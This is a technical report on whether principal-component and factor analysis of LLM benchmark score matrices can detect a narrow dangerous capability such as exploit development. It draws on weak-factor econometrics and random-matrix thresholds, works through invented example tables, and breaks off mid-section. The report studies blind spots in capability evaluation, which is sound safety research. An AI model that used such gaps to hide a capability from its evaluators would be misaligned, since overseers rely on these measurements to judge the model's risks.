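# Can broad benchmark suites detect a narrow dangerous capability? What weak-factor theory predicts for matrices of model scores

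## What would it mean for a dangerous capability to be a factor in a table of benchmark scores?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, publish dozens of benchmark results with each release, on tasks ranging from competition mathematics to software repair. These results can be collected in a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) assembles one from public sources, with 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of its cells are filled, since nobody runs every benchmark on every model.

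Scores in such tables are positively correlated, so a model that does well on mathematics tends to do well on coding and science questions too. As Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people's scores on different mental tests in 1904, and he proposed a single unobserved quantity, general intelligence, to account for it. Factor analysis grew out of that proposal and tries to explain a wide table of scores by a few unobserved quantities, called factors.

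The safety question is about a skill that might not improve in step with the others. Suppose models became good at breaking into computers while their other scores moved as usual. Would the pattern of the whole table change in a way a statistician could recognise?

### Dangerous capabilities

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes whether a model has skills that could cause extreme harm, which it calls dangerous capabilities, from whether the model is inclined to use them harmfully. Its list of dangerous capabilities includes cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation. It leaves out generic skills such as browsing the internet, even though those also contribute to harm. This omission assumes that a harmful skill can be separated from the general competence underlying it, which a factor analysis would have to confirm.

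Testers have mostly settled on three domains: cyber, biology and chemistry, and autonomy. The UK's AI Security Institute works in all three, according to its *Read the Frontier AI Trends Report*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* adds radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

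A benchmark score, and therefore any factor computed from scores, can at best capture a model's skill, which is only part of what makes a capability dangerous. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible route to harm, and that depends on who holds the model and what else they have. The guide cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found no significant effect on completing the multistage work.

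Evaluators also tend to keep hazard results separate from other benchmark results. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for dangerous-capability testing, describes the closest earlier work as tied to one vendor, limited to one capability, or reported as separate measurements that do not combine into a single profile. Putting a hazard benchmark in the same table as ordinary benchmarks is therefore a choice about how to analyse it.

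### A table small enough to work by hand

The scores below are invented, and chosen so that the arithmetic comes out evenly. They cover six models on eight benchmarks, the last two of which are hazard benchmarks.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Coding | Science | Long documents | Tool use | Virology trouble-shooting (hazard) | Exploit development (hazard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 41 | 47 | 36 | 49 | 33 | 25 | 13 |
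| B | 60 | 46 | 48 | 41 | 52 | 35 | 31 | 20 |
| C | 67 | 52 | 61 | 49 | 57 | 44 | 38 | 29 |
| D | 71 | 56 | 59 | 49 | 65 | 48 | 42 | 39 |
| E | 80 | 66 | 72 | 59 | 74 | 55 | 51 | 36 |
| F | 85 | 69 | 73 | 66 | 75 | 61 | 53 | 43 |
| Average | 70 | 55 | 60 | 50 | 62 | 46 | 40 | 30 |

On every benchmark, Model A comes last and Model F comes first. One number per model, its general ability, reproduces nearly the whole table. We can give the six models abilities of −1.4, −1.0, −0.2, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.4, which have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each predicted score is then the benchmark's average plus ten points times the model's ability. For Model B on coding, the prediction is 60 − 10 = 50, and the actual score is 48.

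The ability score is a factor, and it is the general factor because every benchmark score rises with it. The ten points are coding's loading, which is how much a benchmark's score changes with the factor. Points are a poor unit for comparing loadings because some benchmarks are noisier than others. Coding's noise, the variation left over after accounting for the factor, has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so its loading is about 4.6 noise standard deviations.

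Model B scores two points lower on coding than the general factor predicts. This difference, the actual score minus the predicted one, is called a residual. It includes noise, which no factor explains, and the contribution of any narrower factors. Model D scores 39 on exploit development, where the general factor predicts 32. It beats Model E on that benchmark but trails it on the other seven. Model D's seven extra points on exploit development could be luck, a quirk of that test, or real skill at attacking software, and we can't tell which from a single score.

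### The factor model in symbols

Let M be the number of models and B the number of benchmarks, and let x(m, b) be the score of model m on benchmark b after subtracting the benchmark's average. With one factor,

x(m, b) = λ(b) f(m) + e(m, b),

where f(m) is the model's value on the factor, λ(b) is the benchmark's loading and e(m, b) is noise. With several factors there is one product for each, and they add up. For the whole table at once this becomes

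X = FΛ′ + e.

X has M rows and B columns. F has a row for each model and a column for each factor. Λ (capital lambda) has a row for each benchmark and a column for each factor, and the prime swaps its rows and columns so that F can be multiplied by it.

Most of the theory comes from econometrics, where the rows are usually months or quarters and the columns are firms or economic indicators. Econometricians write T for the number of rows and n or N for the number of columns; this report writes M and B. Bai and Ng (2023), in *Approximate Factor Models with Weaker Loadings*, note that the rows and columns may be other things, provided the data meet the assumptions. They use the approximate factor model, which allows the noise in different cells to be weakly correlated. The older strict model required uncorrelated noise, which is a strong assumption for economic data and at least as strong for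 benchmark scores.

### Covariance, eigenvalues and principal components

Nobody observes F or Λ, so an analyst has to work back to them from how the columns move together. The covariance of two benchmarks is the average, over models, of the product of their deviations from their own averages. It is large and positive when the same models do well on both. In the invented table all 28 pairs of benchmarks have covariances between 95 and 101. The factor model accounts for this directly. When the factors are uncorrelated with one another and each has variance one,

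Cov(X) = ΛΛ′ + Cov(e),

and two benchmarks with loadings of ten should have a covariance near 10 × 10 = 100.

A principal component is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores. The first component uses the weights that make this sum vary most across models, with the squared weights adding up to one. Its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. Each later component does the same with the variation left over from the earlier ones, and its variance is the next largest eigenvalue. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of all the benchmarks, so each one's share of that total is the fraction of the table's variance that its component accounts for.

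In the invented table, the first component gives every benchmark the same weight, 0.354, and its eigenvalue is 800 out of a total of 825, or 97%. The other eigenvalues are 16.1, 4.8, 3.0 and 1.4. Analysts take a large drop after the first eigenvalue as a sign that a table has one dominant factor. But the second eigenvalue is also well above the third, and its component has a weight of 0.88 on exploit development, followed by coding at 0.38 with the opposite sign. Most of this second component comes from Model D's single score of 39, which is weak grounds for calling it a cyber factor.

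Components and factors also differ in how they treat measurement error. Principal components are meant to explain all the variance, including the error, whereas a factor model separates the error out (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). A general factor summarizes correlations but doesn't identify what causes them. In one large set of scores, Kearns found that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size.

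Narrow abilities are also hard to identify because the data fix the factors only up to rotation, meaning that many different mixtures of them fit the table equally well. Principal components are one such set of mixtures, chosen for mathematical convenience. Freyaldenhoven (2020), in *Identification Through Sparsity in Factor Models*, simulated 207 variables driven by two factors, each affecting 120 of them. The two principal components loaded on variables across the whole set, and neither resembled either true factor. Zeng and Papailiopoulos find the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym at one end of their second component, beside competition mathematics and web-search tests, so its position there is equally weak evidence for and against a cyber ability.

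### Pervasive, weak and local factors

How easily a factor can be found depends heavily on how many benchmarks it affects. If the sum of its squared loadings over all B benchmarks grows like B^α as the suite gets larger, then α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, is the factor's strength.

At α = 1 the factor is pervasive, meaning it affects a fixed share of the benchmarks however many there are. General capability is the obvious example. All 133 benchmarks in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix load on the matrix's first component with the same sign and similar magnitude. If each loading were 5 in noise units, the sum of the squared loadings would be 200 for a suite of eight benchmarks and 3,325 for a suite of 133.

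A factor with α below 1 is weak, and *Factor Models with Local Factors* (Freyaldenhoven, 2021) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The factor may affect every benchmark slightly. For example, skill at formatting answers the way automatic graders expect might raise every score by a fraction of a point. Theorists represent this with loadings that shrink as B grows, which keeps the effect small relative to the noise, but they don't mean that adding a benchmark weakens the factor's effect on the others. Alternatively, the factor may be local, which means it affects only a few benchmarks, but strongly. Freyaldenhoven's example is a shock that moves only the stocks in one industry, whose size is proportional to the square root of the number of stocks in the market. This factor has α = 1/2. In a suite of 133 benchmarks, the counterpart would be an exploit-development ability that raises scores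 on about twelve of them.

Now suppose only two benchmarks measure the ability, however large the suite becomes. If each has a loading of 5, the sum of squared loadings stays at 50, so α = 0. Bai and Ng report that principal components stop being reliable estimates in this case, even in very large tables. The definition of a factor also becomes ambiguous. Freyaldenhoven shows that one can describe a factor that affects only two variables equally well as no factor plus some correlation between those variables' noise, because both descriptions satisfy the model's assumptions.

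Strength in this sense depends on the suite as much as on the ability. A single table has no α, because α describes what happens as columns are added. If a suite's developers add cyber tests in proportion to everything else, skill at writing exploits becomes a pervasive factor. If they add a hundred mathematics and coding benchmarks but keep only two hazard tests, the same skill becomes an extremely local factor, even though no model has changed.

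### Three things that could happen

Split a model's harmful skill into the part that its general ability predicts and a remainder:

h(m) = a f(m) + u(m).

What a factor analysis turns up depends on u.

If u is close to zero for every model, the capability rises and falls with the general factor. A hazard benchmark is then one more measure of general ability and produces no eigenvalue of its own, but a model's average score still indicates roughly how much of the dangerous skill it has.

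If u varies a lot between models and enough benchmarks respond strongly to it, the capability forms a separate, visible factor, with an eigenvalue clearly larger than those that noise produces. People hoping for a statistical early warning have this outcome in mind.

The remaining possibility is that u differs between models but too few benchmarks respond to it, or they respond too weakly. Its eigenvalue then falls among the noise eigenvalues, which hides the capability. The general factor also absorbs a little of the capability's effect on the scores. If we estimate Model D's general ability from the seven other benchmarks, we predict an exploit development score of 31, eight points below the actual score. Including the exploit score in the average raises the prediction to 32 and reduces the gap to seven points.

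Whether a dangerous capability tracks general ability or is lost in noise, the eigenvalues show a single dominant factor and nothing else that stands out. In the first case, a mid-ranking model has mid-ranking skill at the harmful task, but in the second, it may be the most dangerous model in the table. Knowing that one factor explains most of the variance is therefore not reassuring until other evidence, such as a second test of the same skill, shows whether the hazard residuals are noise.

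### A factor across models, or one unusual model?

A dangerous capability is a factor if the hazard benchmarks, which are columns in the table, vary together across many models beyond what general ability explains. Whether a new model has an unusual ability is a separate question about one row. The arithmetic shows why answering one question doesn't answer the other, though people often treat it as if it does.

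Suppose exactly one of M models has an extra skill that raises its score on a benchmark by eight points. The skill adds 64 × (M − 1)/M² to the variance of that benchmark's column. This is 8.9 for six models, well above the noise variance of 4.7 on the coding benchmark in the invented table, but only 0.75 for 84 models. Every ordinary model added to the table makes the exceptional one harder to find in the covariances, even though its residual in that cell is still eight points, several times the usual noise.

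The first model to cross a danger threshold is in this position. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, a model at that level, given suitable tools and access, can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of hardened systems and build working attacks on them without human steering. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, and the company based its judgement on evaluations of Astra itself. Conversely, if some developers' models are consistently a little better at cyber tasks than their general ability predicts, and others a little worse, the table can contain a real cyber factor for years without any single release looking unusual.

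## How weak can a factor be before principal components stop recovering it?

Principal components find a factor by averaging. If twelve benchmarks respond to an exploit-development ability, each score mixes the ability with noise of its own, and a weighted sum of the twelve keeps the ability while much of the noise cancels. Suppose for a moment that an analyst knows the loadings and has already removed the general factor. The natural estimate of a model's value on the narrow factor is

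f̂(m) = Σ λ(b) x(m, b) / Σ λ(b)²,

where both sums run over the benchmarks. If the noise is independent with a standard deviation of one, the error in f̂(m) has variance 1/Σ λ(b)². Two benchmarks with loadings of 5 give a sum of 50 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.14, which is small beside the factor's own standard deviation of one. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.5 give an error of 1.41, and the estimate is then mostly noise.

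In practice the analyst doesn't know the loadings and has to estimate them from the same M models. This adds a further error that grows with the number of columns unrelated to the factor.

### Growing eigenvalues and bounded noise

The approximate factor model comes from Chamberlain and Rothschild's 1983 work on large asset markets. In *The Dynamic, the Static, and the Weak*, Barigozzi and Hallin (2024) state it as a condition on eigenvalues. As the number of columns grows, each factor's eigenvalue must go to infinity, while every eigenvalue of the noise covariance matrix stays below a fixed bound. Factors are therefore distinguished from noise by a gap between eigenvalues that keeps widening as columns are added. Because the condition describes a limit, no finite table can satisfy or violate it.

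The bound on the noise allows some correlation. Suppose five coding benchmarks have noise terms with variance one that correlate at 0.5 with one another because the benchmarks share a grader. The largest eigenvalue of their noise covariance matrix is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, whatever else the suite contains. If instead every pair among 133 benchmarks had noise correlated at 0.5, the largest eigenvalue would be 1 + 132 × 0.5 = 67 and would keep rising with B, so the noise would effectively be another factor. Very large but very improbable errors can also break the bound. *Approximate Quantile Factor Models* (2026) constructs an example in which they drive the largest noise eigenvalue to infinity, although a quantile-based method still recovers the factors at its usual rate.

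Chamberlain and Rothschild did not specify how fast a factor's eigenvalue must grow. Their own definition did not even require it to grow, so it leaves the number of factors open. They did not deal with estimation either. The economists who did, in the early 2000s, required the eigenvalues to grow in proportion to B, which is the pervasive case, α = 1, and this assumption then became routine. *How weak are weak factors?* (Bykhovskaya, Gorin and Sodin, 2025) reviews about 120 papers that use factor models or related techniques, published in the five leading economics journals between 2015 and 2025. The vast majority assumed strong factors without formally checking for them.

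### Small loadings everywhere, or large ones in a few places

A suite of 133 benchmarks could contain a factor with a loading of 0.5 on every one of them, which makes the sum of squared loadings 33. It could also contain a factor with loadings of 1.66 on twelve benchmarks and zero on the other 121, and that sum is 33 too. Someone interested in dangerous capabilities would care a good deal about which of these was present. The eigenvalues are no help, since a factor with variance one contributes an eigenvalue equal to its sum of squared loadings, however the loadings are distributed. (The eigenvectors do differ, and Freyaldenhoven builds an estimator on that difference.)

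Noise can change this eigenvalue only by a limited amount, because Weyl's inequality bounds how far adding one matrix can shift the singular values of another. A singular value of the score matrix, suitably scaled, is the square root of an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. For example, a factor with twelve loadings of 5 has a sum of squared loadings of 300. If its loadings are orthogonal to those of the other factors and the largest noise eigenvalue is 4, the square root of the observed eigenvalue must lie within √4 = 2 of √300 ≈ 17.3, so the eigenvalue lies between about 235 and 373. If the sum of squared loadings is only 4, the same calculation allows any value from 0 to 16, and the analyst can't learn anything about the factor from the eigenvalue.

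Freyaldenhoven's first theorem generalizes this calculation. When a factor's sum of squared loadings grows like B^α, so does its eigenvalue, while the eigenvalues due to noise stay bounded. This holds whether the loadings are thinly spread or concentrated.

When factors vary in strength, the eigenvalues should decline gradually, without the clear gap that textbook factor models predict. Real tables tend to show this pattern. On 94 US economic series, three established estimators based on the eigenvalues found one, three and eight factors. An analyst who keeps only the factors before the biggest drop in a scree plot (a plot of the eigenvalues in descending order) is choosing, probably unintentionally, how weak a factor can be and still count.

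### What each exponent allows

Onatski (2012) showed that in the extreme case of α = 0, principal components are inconsistent, meaning that their error does not shrink to zero as the table grows. An inconsistent estimate can still be accurate, though. With known loadings, the two benchmarks with loadings of 5 left an error of 0.14, which would be the same in a suite of any size.

Bykhovskaya and colleagues describe the recovery of a weak factor by the angle between its estimated and true directions. If the factor's strength is above a critical value, which depends on the shape of the table, the angle is less than 90 degrees and the estimate carries some information about the true direction. Below that value, the angle is 90 degrees in the limit and the estimate is uninformative.

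Bai and Ng work out what happens between 0 and 1. They find that the squared error in the estimated factors, averaged over models, is of the order

1/B^α + (B^(1−α)/M)².

The first term is the noise that remains after averaging across the benchmarks that carry the factor. The second is the error from having to estimate the loadings. It shrinks only if B^(1−α)/M goes to zero, so a weaker factor needs more models. With 84 models and 133 benchmarks, this ratio is 0.01 for a pervasive factor (α = 1), 0.14 at α = 1/2 and 0.47 at α = 1/4. The formula leaves out constants, so these values show how estimation gets harder as the factor weakens but don't predict the size of the error.

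What an analyst can get depends on the quantity wanted.

| Quantity | Strength required | Main further conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the factors jointly, error averaged over models | α > 0 | B^(1−α)/M → 0 | Bai and Ng |
| The loadings of one benchmark | α > 0 | B^(1−α)/M → 0 | Bai and Ng |
| The factor values of one model | α > 1/3 | B^(3(1−α)/2)/M → 0 | Bai and Ng |
| Normally distributed errors, for the usual confidence intervals | α > 1/2 | √M/B^α, B^(1−α)/√M and B^(3/2−α)/M → 0 | Bai and Ng |
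| One particular factor, under its own name | α > 1/2 | B/M → a constant; factors uncorrelated, loadings orthogonal | Freyaldenhoven |

When the factors in a table differ in strength, the α in Bai and Ng's conditions is the α of the weakest factor the analyst wants to keep.

The third row matters most for deciding whether to release a model, because that decision concerns one model's value on the factor. Its threshold is higher than the one for loadings because the model's own scores helped set the weights applied to them, so the errors in the weights are not independent of the model's noise. Bai and Ng bound the resulting term, and part of their bound is of order B^((1−3α)/2), which shrinks as B grows only if α exceeds 1/3. The condition on the number of models is also harder to meet. The theorem requires B^(3(1−α)/2)/M to approach zero, but for 84 models and 133 benchmarks it is 0.47 at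 α = 1/2 and 1.6 at α = 1/3.

Bai and Ng also show that the error in the fitted scores, averaged over every cell of the table, falls at the rate 1/B + 1/M whether the factors are strong or weak. They call this "somewhat surprising". It happens because a weak factor accounts for little of the total variation, so estimating it badly adds little to the average error. A factor model can therefore reproduce a matrix of benchmark scores almost perfectly and still misplace the models on the one narrow ability of concern.

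### Why one paper says one-third and another says one-half

Bai and Ng study the same estimator as Freyaldenhoven but measure a different error, so the two thresholds only appear to conflict. Bai and Ng compare the estimated factors with F multiplied by a rotation matrix H, so they count the estimate as successful if the components together contain the true factors in any mixture. Freyaldenhoven compares the k-th component with the k-th factor, which requires H to approach the identity matrix. He obtains this by assuming that the true factors are uncorrelated and their loading vectors orthogonal.

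How much the mixing matters depends on how strong the neighbouring factors are. If a general factor has a loading of 5 on all 133 benchmarks and a cyber factor has a loading of 5 on twelve of them, their loading vectors overlap, which breaks the orthogonality assumption. Even so, without any noise, the second component would be 0.995 times the cyber factor minus 0.098 times the general factor, which is close enough to the cyber factor for most purposes. The mixing is small because the general factor is so much larger than the cyber factor.

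Suppose two narrow factors, such as exploit development and agentic coding, are equally strong, and each loads equally on twelve benchmarks, six of which they share. If we ignore the general factor, the components are proportional to the sum and the difference of the two abilities, and each correlates at only 0.71 with either ability. The components have recovered the factors in Bai and Ng's sense, but nobody could read a model's exploit-development skill from either component alone.

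Noise does its own mixing when one factor is pervasive and another is not. Freyaldenhoven bounds the error in the k-th factor by terms of the order

B^(1−2α_k), B^(1/2−α_k) and B^(α₁/4−α_k/2),

where α₁ is the strength of the strongest factor. With a pervasive general factor, α₁ = 1, and all three terms vanish only if α_k is above 1/2. The last term is the slow one. At α_k = 3/4 it falls like B^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many benchmarks. Bai and Ng meet a similar obstacle when they turn to the fitted score in a single cell, where their argument needs the weakest factor's exponent to exceed half the strongest one's. Beside a general factor, that is 1/2 again.

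Freyaldenhoven's theorem proves that strength above one-half is enough, but not that it is necessary. Barigozzi and Hallin read it as a limit on what principal components can recover, and a simulation in the same paper supports that reading, at least for the data it used. Each simulated table had one factor that affected every variable and one local factor. The entries below are the average correlations between the estimated and true local factors over 1,000 repetitions, with the number of variables the local factor affected in brackets.

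| Local factor affects | n = 81 | n = 256 | n = 625 | n = 1,296 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^(3/4) variables | 0.754 (27) | 0.951 (64) | 0.976 (125) | 0.984 (216) |
| n^(1/2) variables | 0.109 (9) | 0.099 (16) | 0.089 (25) | 0.079 (36) |
| n^(1/4) variables | 0.067 (3) | 0.050 (4) | 0.041 (5) | 0.040 (6) |

In the middle row, the estimate gets worse from left to right even though the local factor gains variables, from 9 to 36. Mixing also can't explain a correlation as low as 0.079. In a table like this, the first component should follow the strong factor closely, and the second is uncorrelated with the first by construction. If the two together contained the local factor, the second would have to resemble it. More likely, the second component captured noise, and the local factor was in a later component or in none. Bai and Ng's more generous thresholds hold in the limit, and a table with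 over a thousand columns can evidently be far from that limit.

### When economists can afford to ignore a weak factor

Economists have another reason for stopping at one-half: weaker factors often don't matter to them. Arbitrage pricing theory, which Stephen Ross proposed in 1976, holds that investors earn a premium only for risks they cannot diversify away. In a portfolio of n stocks where every weight is small compared with 1/√n, a factor that moves n^α of the stocks can contribute at most about n^α times the largest weight. As n grows, this contribution vanishes if α is 1/2 or less. The cutoff depends on how well investors diversify. *A Generalized Factor Model with Local Factors* (Freyaldenhoven 2019), an earlier draft, shows that if the weights shrink faster than n^(−γ), for some γ above one-half, only factors with α above γ carry a premium.

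A similar threshold applies to national output. In an economy of n equal firms, where every shock has variance one, independent shocks to each firm add 1/n to the variance of total growth. A shock that hits n^α firms together adds (n^α/n)² = n^(2α−2). This equals 1/n when α = 1/2, so a shared shock starts to matter when it hits about √n firms. With 10,000 firms, the independent shocks add 0.0001, and so does a shock to a sector of 100 firms. A shock to 1,000 firms adds a hundred times as much, and a shock to ten firms adds 0.000001, too little to notice in the national accounts.

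In these two cases, the factors that principal components may fail to recover are also ones an economist can ignore. This coincidence doesn't hold for dangerous capabilities. Both arguments are about whether a local shock affects an average, either of returns in a portfolio or of growth across firms. A skill at writing exploits that adds eight points to two benchmarks out of 133 raises a model's average score by 0.12 points. Anyone who wants an overall ranking of models can ignore it, just as a diversified investor can ignore trouble in one small industry. But the harm someone could do with the model depends on the skill itself, not on how many cyber benchmarks the suite includes.

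A factor below the square-root rate is hard to estimate in both economic data and matrices of model scores. Economists can usually ignore such a factor, but in a score matrix, the factor that principal components miss may be the one the tests were run to detect.

### The square root is a rate

The theory does not set a minimum of twelve cyber benchmarks for a suite of 133, even though the square root of 133 is about 11.5. Saying that a factor affects a number of benchmarks of order B^(1/2) allows any constant multiplier, so 3√B and √B/3 both qualify, and at B = 133 they are about 35 benchmarks and 4. The error also depends just as much on the size of the loadings, which the count leaves out. In Freyaldenhoven's simulation, principal components recovered a local factor reasonably well when it affected 27 of 81 variables, but hardly at all when it affected 36 of 1,296. With different loadings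 or less noise, the same 36 variables could be enough. Given known loadings of 5 on each and independent noise, they would determine a model's factor value to within about 0.03.

Barigozzi and Hallin doubt that exponents below one describe anything in most data. They argue that columns usually have no natural order, so no conclusion should depend on one. In their example, a single factor drives 240 variables, a third with loadings of 0.25, a third with loadings of 1 and a third with larger ones. They track the first eigenvalue as they add these same variables in three different orders. If the strongest variables enter first, the eigenvalue's growth slows down and the factor looks weak. If the weakest enter first, the growth speeds up and the factor looks stronger than pervasive. If large and small loadings alternate, the eigenvalue grows linearly.

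They then assume exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the columns doesn't change their joint statistical behaviour. Each new column must then add the same expected amount to an eigenvalue, so the eigenvalue either grows in proportion to B or doesn't grow. They conclude that weak factors are "nowhere". To illustrate this, they shuffle 126 monthly US economic series 100 times. All eight leading eigenvalues grow roughly linearly as series are added, the later ones with shallower slopes. On this view, what other economists call a weak factor is an ordinary factor with a small slope.

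This criticism seems right for a single score matrix, which has no α. Barigozzi and Hallin point out that the data cannot show whether a block's share of the columns would stay constant or shrink towards zero if the table grew, and that the actual share is likely to give the better approximation. The factor is equally hard to find in either case, because the scores in the table are the same.

Exchangeability is a much less natural assumption about how benchmark suites grow. Barigozzi and Hallin acknowledge that data with an intrinsic block structure are different, and a suite has obvious blocks, such as mathematics, coding and cyber. People decide which blocks to extend, and they may well let the share of hazard tests fall. Assuming exchangeability wouldn't help much either, because a factor that affects at most two columns has a bounded eigenvalue and counts as noise by definition, however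 large its loadings.

Besides changing the label, growth of that kind makes the factor harder to estimate. Freyaldenhoven connects his theory to a simulation study by Boivin and Ng (2006), in which adding series unrelated to a factor made principal components estimate it less accurately. The added series contain no information about the factor, but the components also fit their chance correlations. A developer who adds a hundred general benchmarks to a suite with two hazard tests learns more about general ability but may well get a worse estimate of the hazardous capability.

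## Would a narrow capability be visible in a matrix of realistic size?

Random-matrix theory, which studies the eigenvalues of large tables of random numbers, gives a threshold for a table with a known number of rows and columns. Growth rates can't be used to answer this section's question, because any real table has only one size.

We start with a table that contains no factor at all. Suppose the analyst has removed the general factor, and every cell now holds independent noise with variance one. With an unlimited supply of models, every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix would equal one. With only M models, some columns correlate by chance. This spreads the eigenvalues out, and the largest settles near

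(1 + √(B/M))².

With 100 models and 40 benchmarks, noise alone is expected to produce a largest component with about 2.66 times the variance of a single column, so a component below that size is not evidence of a factor.

Now suppose k benchmarks respond to a narrow ability, each with loading λ. The size of this factor is the sum of its squared loadings, s = kλ², and its true eigenvalue is 1 + s. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved that the largest eigenvalue computed from the data separates from the noise only if

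s > √(B/M).

Above this threshold, the computed eigenvalue settles near

(1 + s)(1 + B/(Ms)).

Below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue is the same as it would be with noise alone. Mathematicians call this change a phase transition, by analogy with freezing. Baik and colleagues admitted that they had no intuitive reason for the critical value, but some algebra partly explains it. The second formula multiplies out to 1 + s + B/M + B/(Ms). This sum is smallest at s = √(B/M), where it exactly equals the largest noise eigenvalue. As s rises above that value, the factor's eigenvalue increases slowly at first, so a factor just above the threshold is still hard to recognise.

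An analyst also wants to know which benchmarks carry the factor and how the models rank on it. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, give formulas for both. They measure accuracy by squared alignment, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions, which runs from 0 to 1. Writing c for B/M, the squared alignments above the threshold are

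benchmark weights: (s² − c)/(s² + cs)

model scores: (s² − c)/(s² + s)

and both are zero below it. If the number of models grows while the suite stays fixed, c goes to zero and the benchmark weights become exact. The alignment of the model scores rises only to s/(1 + s), because testing more models does nothing about the noise in any one model's results.

### Four hazard benchmarks in a suite of forty

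Suppose a matrix has 100 models and 40 benchmarks, and four hazard benchmarks have a loading of 0.5 on a narrow ability. A model one standard deviation above average in that ability then scores half a noise standard deviation higher on each of the four. The factor's size is 4 × 0.5² = 1, which exceeds the threshold of √(40/100) = 0.63.

It doesn't clear it by much. The formula puts the factor's eigenvalue at 2.80, against 2.66 for noise, and both numbers vary from table to table. According to Baik and colleagues' formula, the factor's eigenvalue has a standard deviation of 0.155 for complex-valued data. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's results imply twice the variance for real numbers, which makes it 0.22. Noise alone would exceed about 2.77 in one table out of twenty. An analyst who used that cut-off would detect the factor only a little more than half the time. (These figures are rough,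 since they apply limits for very large tables to a fairly small one.)

The squared alignment is 0.6/1.4 = 0.43 for the benchmark weights and 0.6/2 = 0.30 for the model scores. The estimated scores would therefore correlate at about 0.55 with the models' true abilities, so they would rank the models badly even when the component is real. If the analyst had known the loadings in advance, the correlation would have been 0.71.

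The loadings matter most. Halving them from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces s from 1 to 0.25 and raises the number of models needed to reach the threshold, B/s², from 40 to 640. Increasing the loadings lowers that number just as quickly. If two benchmarks have loadings of 5, then s = 50, and with 100 models the factor stays above the threshold until the suite has 250,000 columns. Even a factor with α = 0 can therefore be easy to detect.

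### When the suite grows around the hazard tests

Suppose the developer adds 360 benchmarks unrelated to the narrow ability. The four hazard benchmarks and the 100 models stay the same, so s is still 1. But the threshold rises to √4 = 2, and the largest noise eigenvalue rises to 9. Because s is now below the threshold, the factor is lost, and the squared alignment falls to zero in the limit.

If 36 of the 360 additions are instead hazard benchmarks with the same loading, then k = 40 and s = 10, five times the threshold.

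| Suite (100 models) | Factor size s | Threshold | Largest noise eigenvalue | Factor's eigenvalue | Squared alignment, benchmark weights | Squared alignment, model scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 benchmarks, 4 hazard | 1 | 0.63 | 2.66 | 2.80 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 400 benchmarks, 4 hazard | 1 | 2 | 9 | hidden | 0 | 0 |
| 400 benchmarks, 40 hazard | 10 | 2 | 9 | 15.4 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Hazard benchmarks make up a tenth of both the smallest suite and the last one. When that share stays constant, s grows in proportion to B while the threshold grows only with the square root of B, so the factor is easier to see in a larger suite. If the number of hazard benchmarks is fixed, adding unrelated benchmarks makes the factor harder to see. In a suite of 400 benchmarks, more than eight hazard benchmarks with loadings of 0.5 are needed before the factor can separate from the noise.

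Economists ran into a version of this problem when they began forecasting with hundreds of series. In *Are more data always better for factor analysis?*, Boivin and Ng (2006) simulated two factors, each driving 20 series. Principal components recovered the two factors with an accuracy of 0.944, where 1 is perfect. Adding 40 series of pure noise reduced this only to 0.942. The harm in these simulations is tiny, though Freyaldenhoven cites them as evidence that unrelated series harm the estimates.

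Unrelated columns do serious damage only to a factor that is already close to the threshold, and Boivin and Ng's factors are far above it. Their sizes are about 17 and 10, even when measured against the noisiest series, while the threshold for 80 series is below 1 whenever there are more than 80 observations.

Boivin and Ng found larger losses in other conditions. In one experiment, with 12,150 configurations, they added series that responded to the factors but were very noisy. The curve they fitted to the results implies that accuracy improves until about 11 such series have been added, and that the whole gain is lost by 22. The figure of 22 is an extrapolation, because no configuration had more than 15. Principal components give a noisy series too much weight, so even a relevant series can make the estimate worse.

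Forecasts also lost accuracy when a strong factor masked the one of interest. In the two-factor simulation, the relative squared error in forecasting a series driven by the weaker factor was 0.30 when the forecaster kept two components and 1.07 with only one. Summarising a score matrix by its first component loses information about any narrow ability in the same way.

On real data, Boivin and Ng compared factors from all 147 of their monthly US series with factors from just 46, covering prices, interest rates, exchange rates and money. They used each set to forecast four measures of real activity a year ahead, and divided the errors by those of a forecast from each measure's own past. The average ratio was 0.76 with all 147 series and 0.63 with the 46. Boivin and Ng suggest that the nominal factors were harder to estimate from the full set because series on output and employment dominated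 it. The smaller set forecast inflation less accurately, with a ratio of 1.05 against 0.81 for the full set, so discarding columns helps only when the remaining ones contain the information the analyst needs.

### Using single questions as columns

An analyst might hope to find more structure by giving each benchmark question its own column. If each of the 40 benchmarks has 250 questions, the matrix has 10,000 columns. With 100 models, the threshold is √(10,000/100) = 10.

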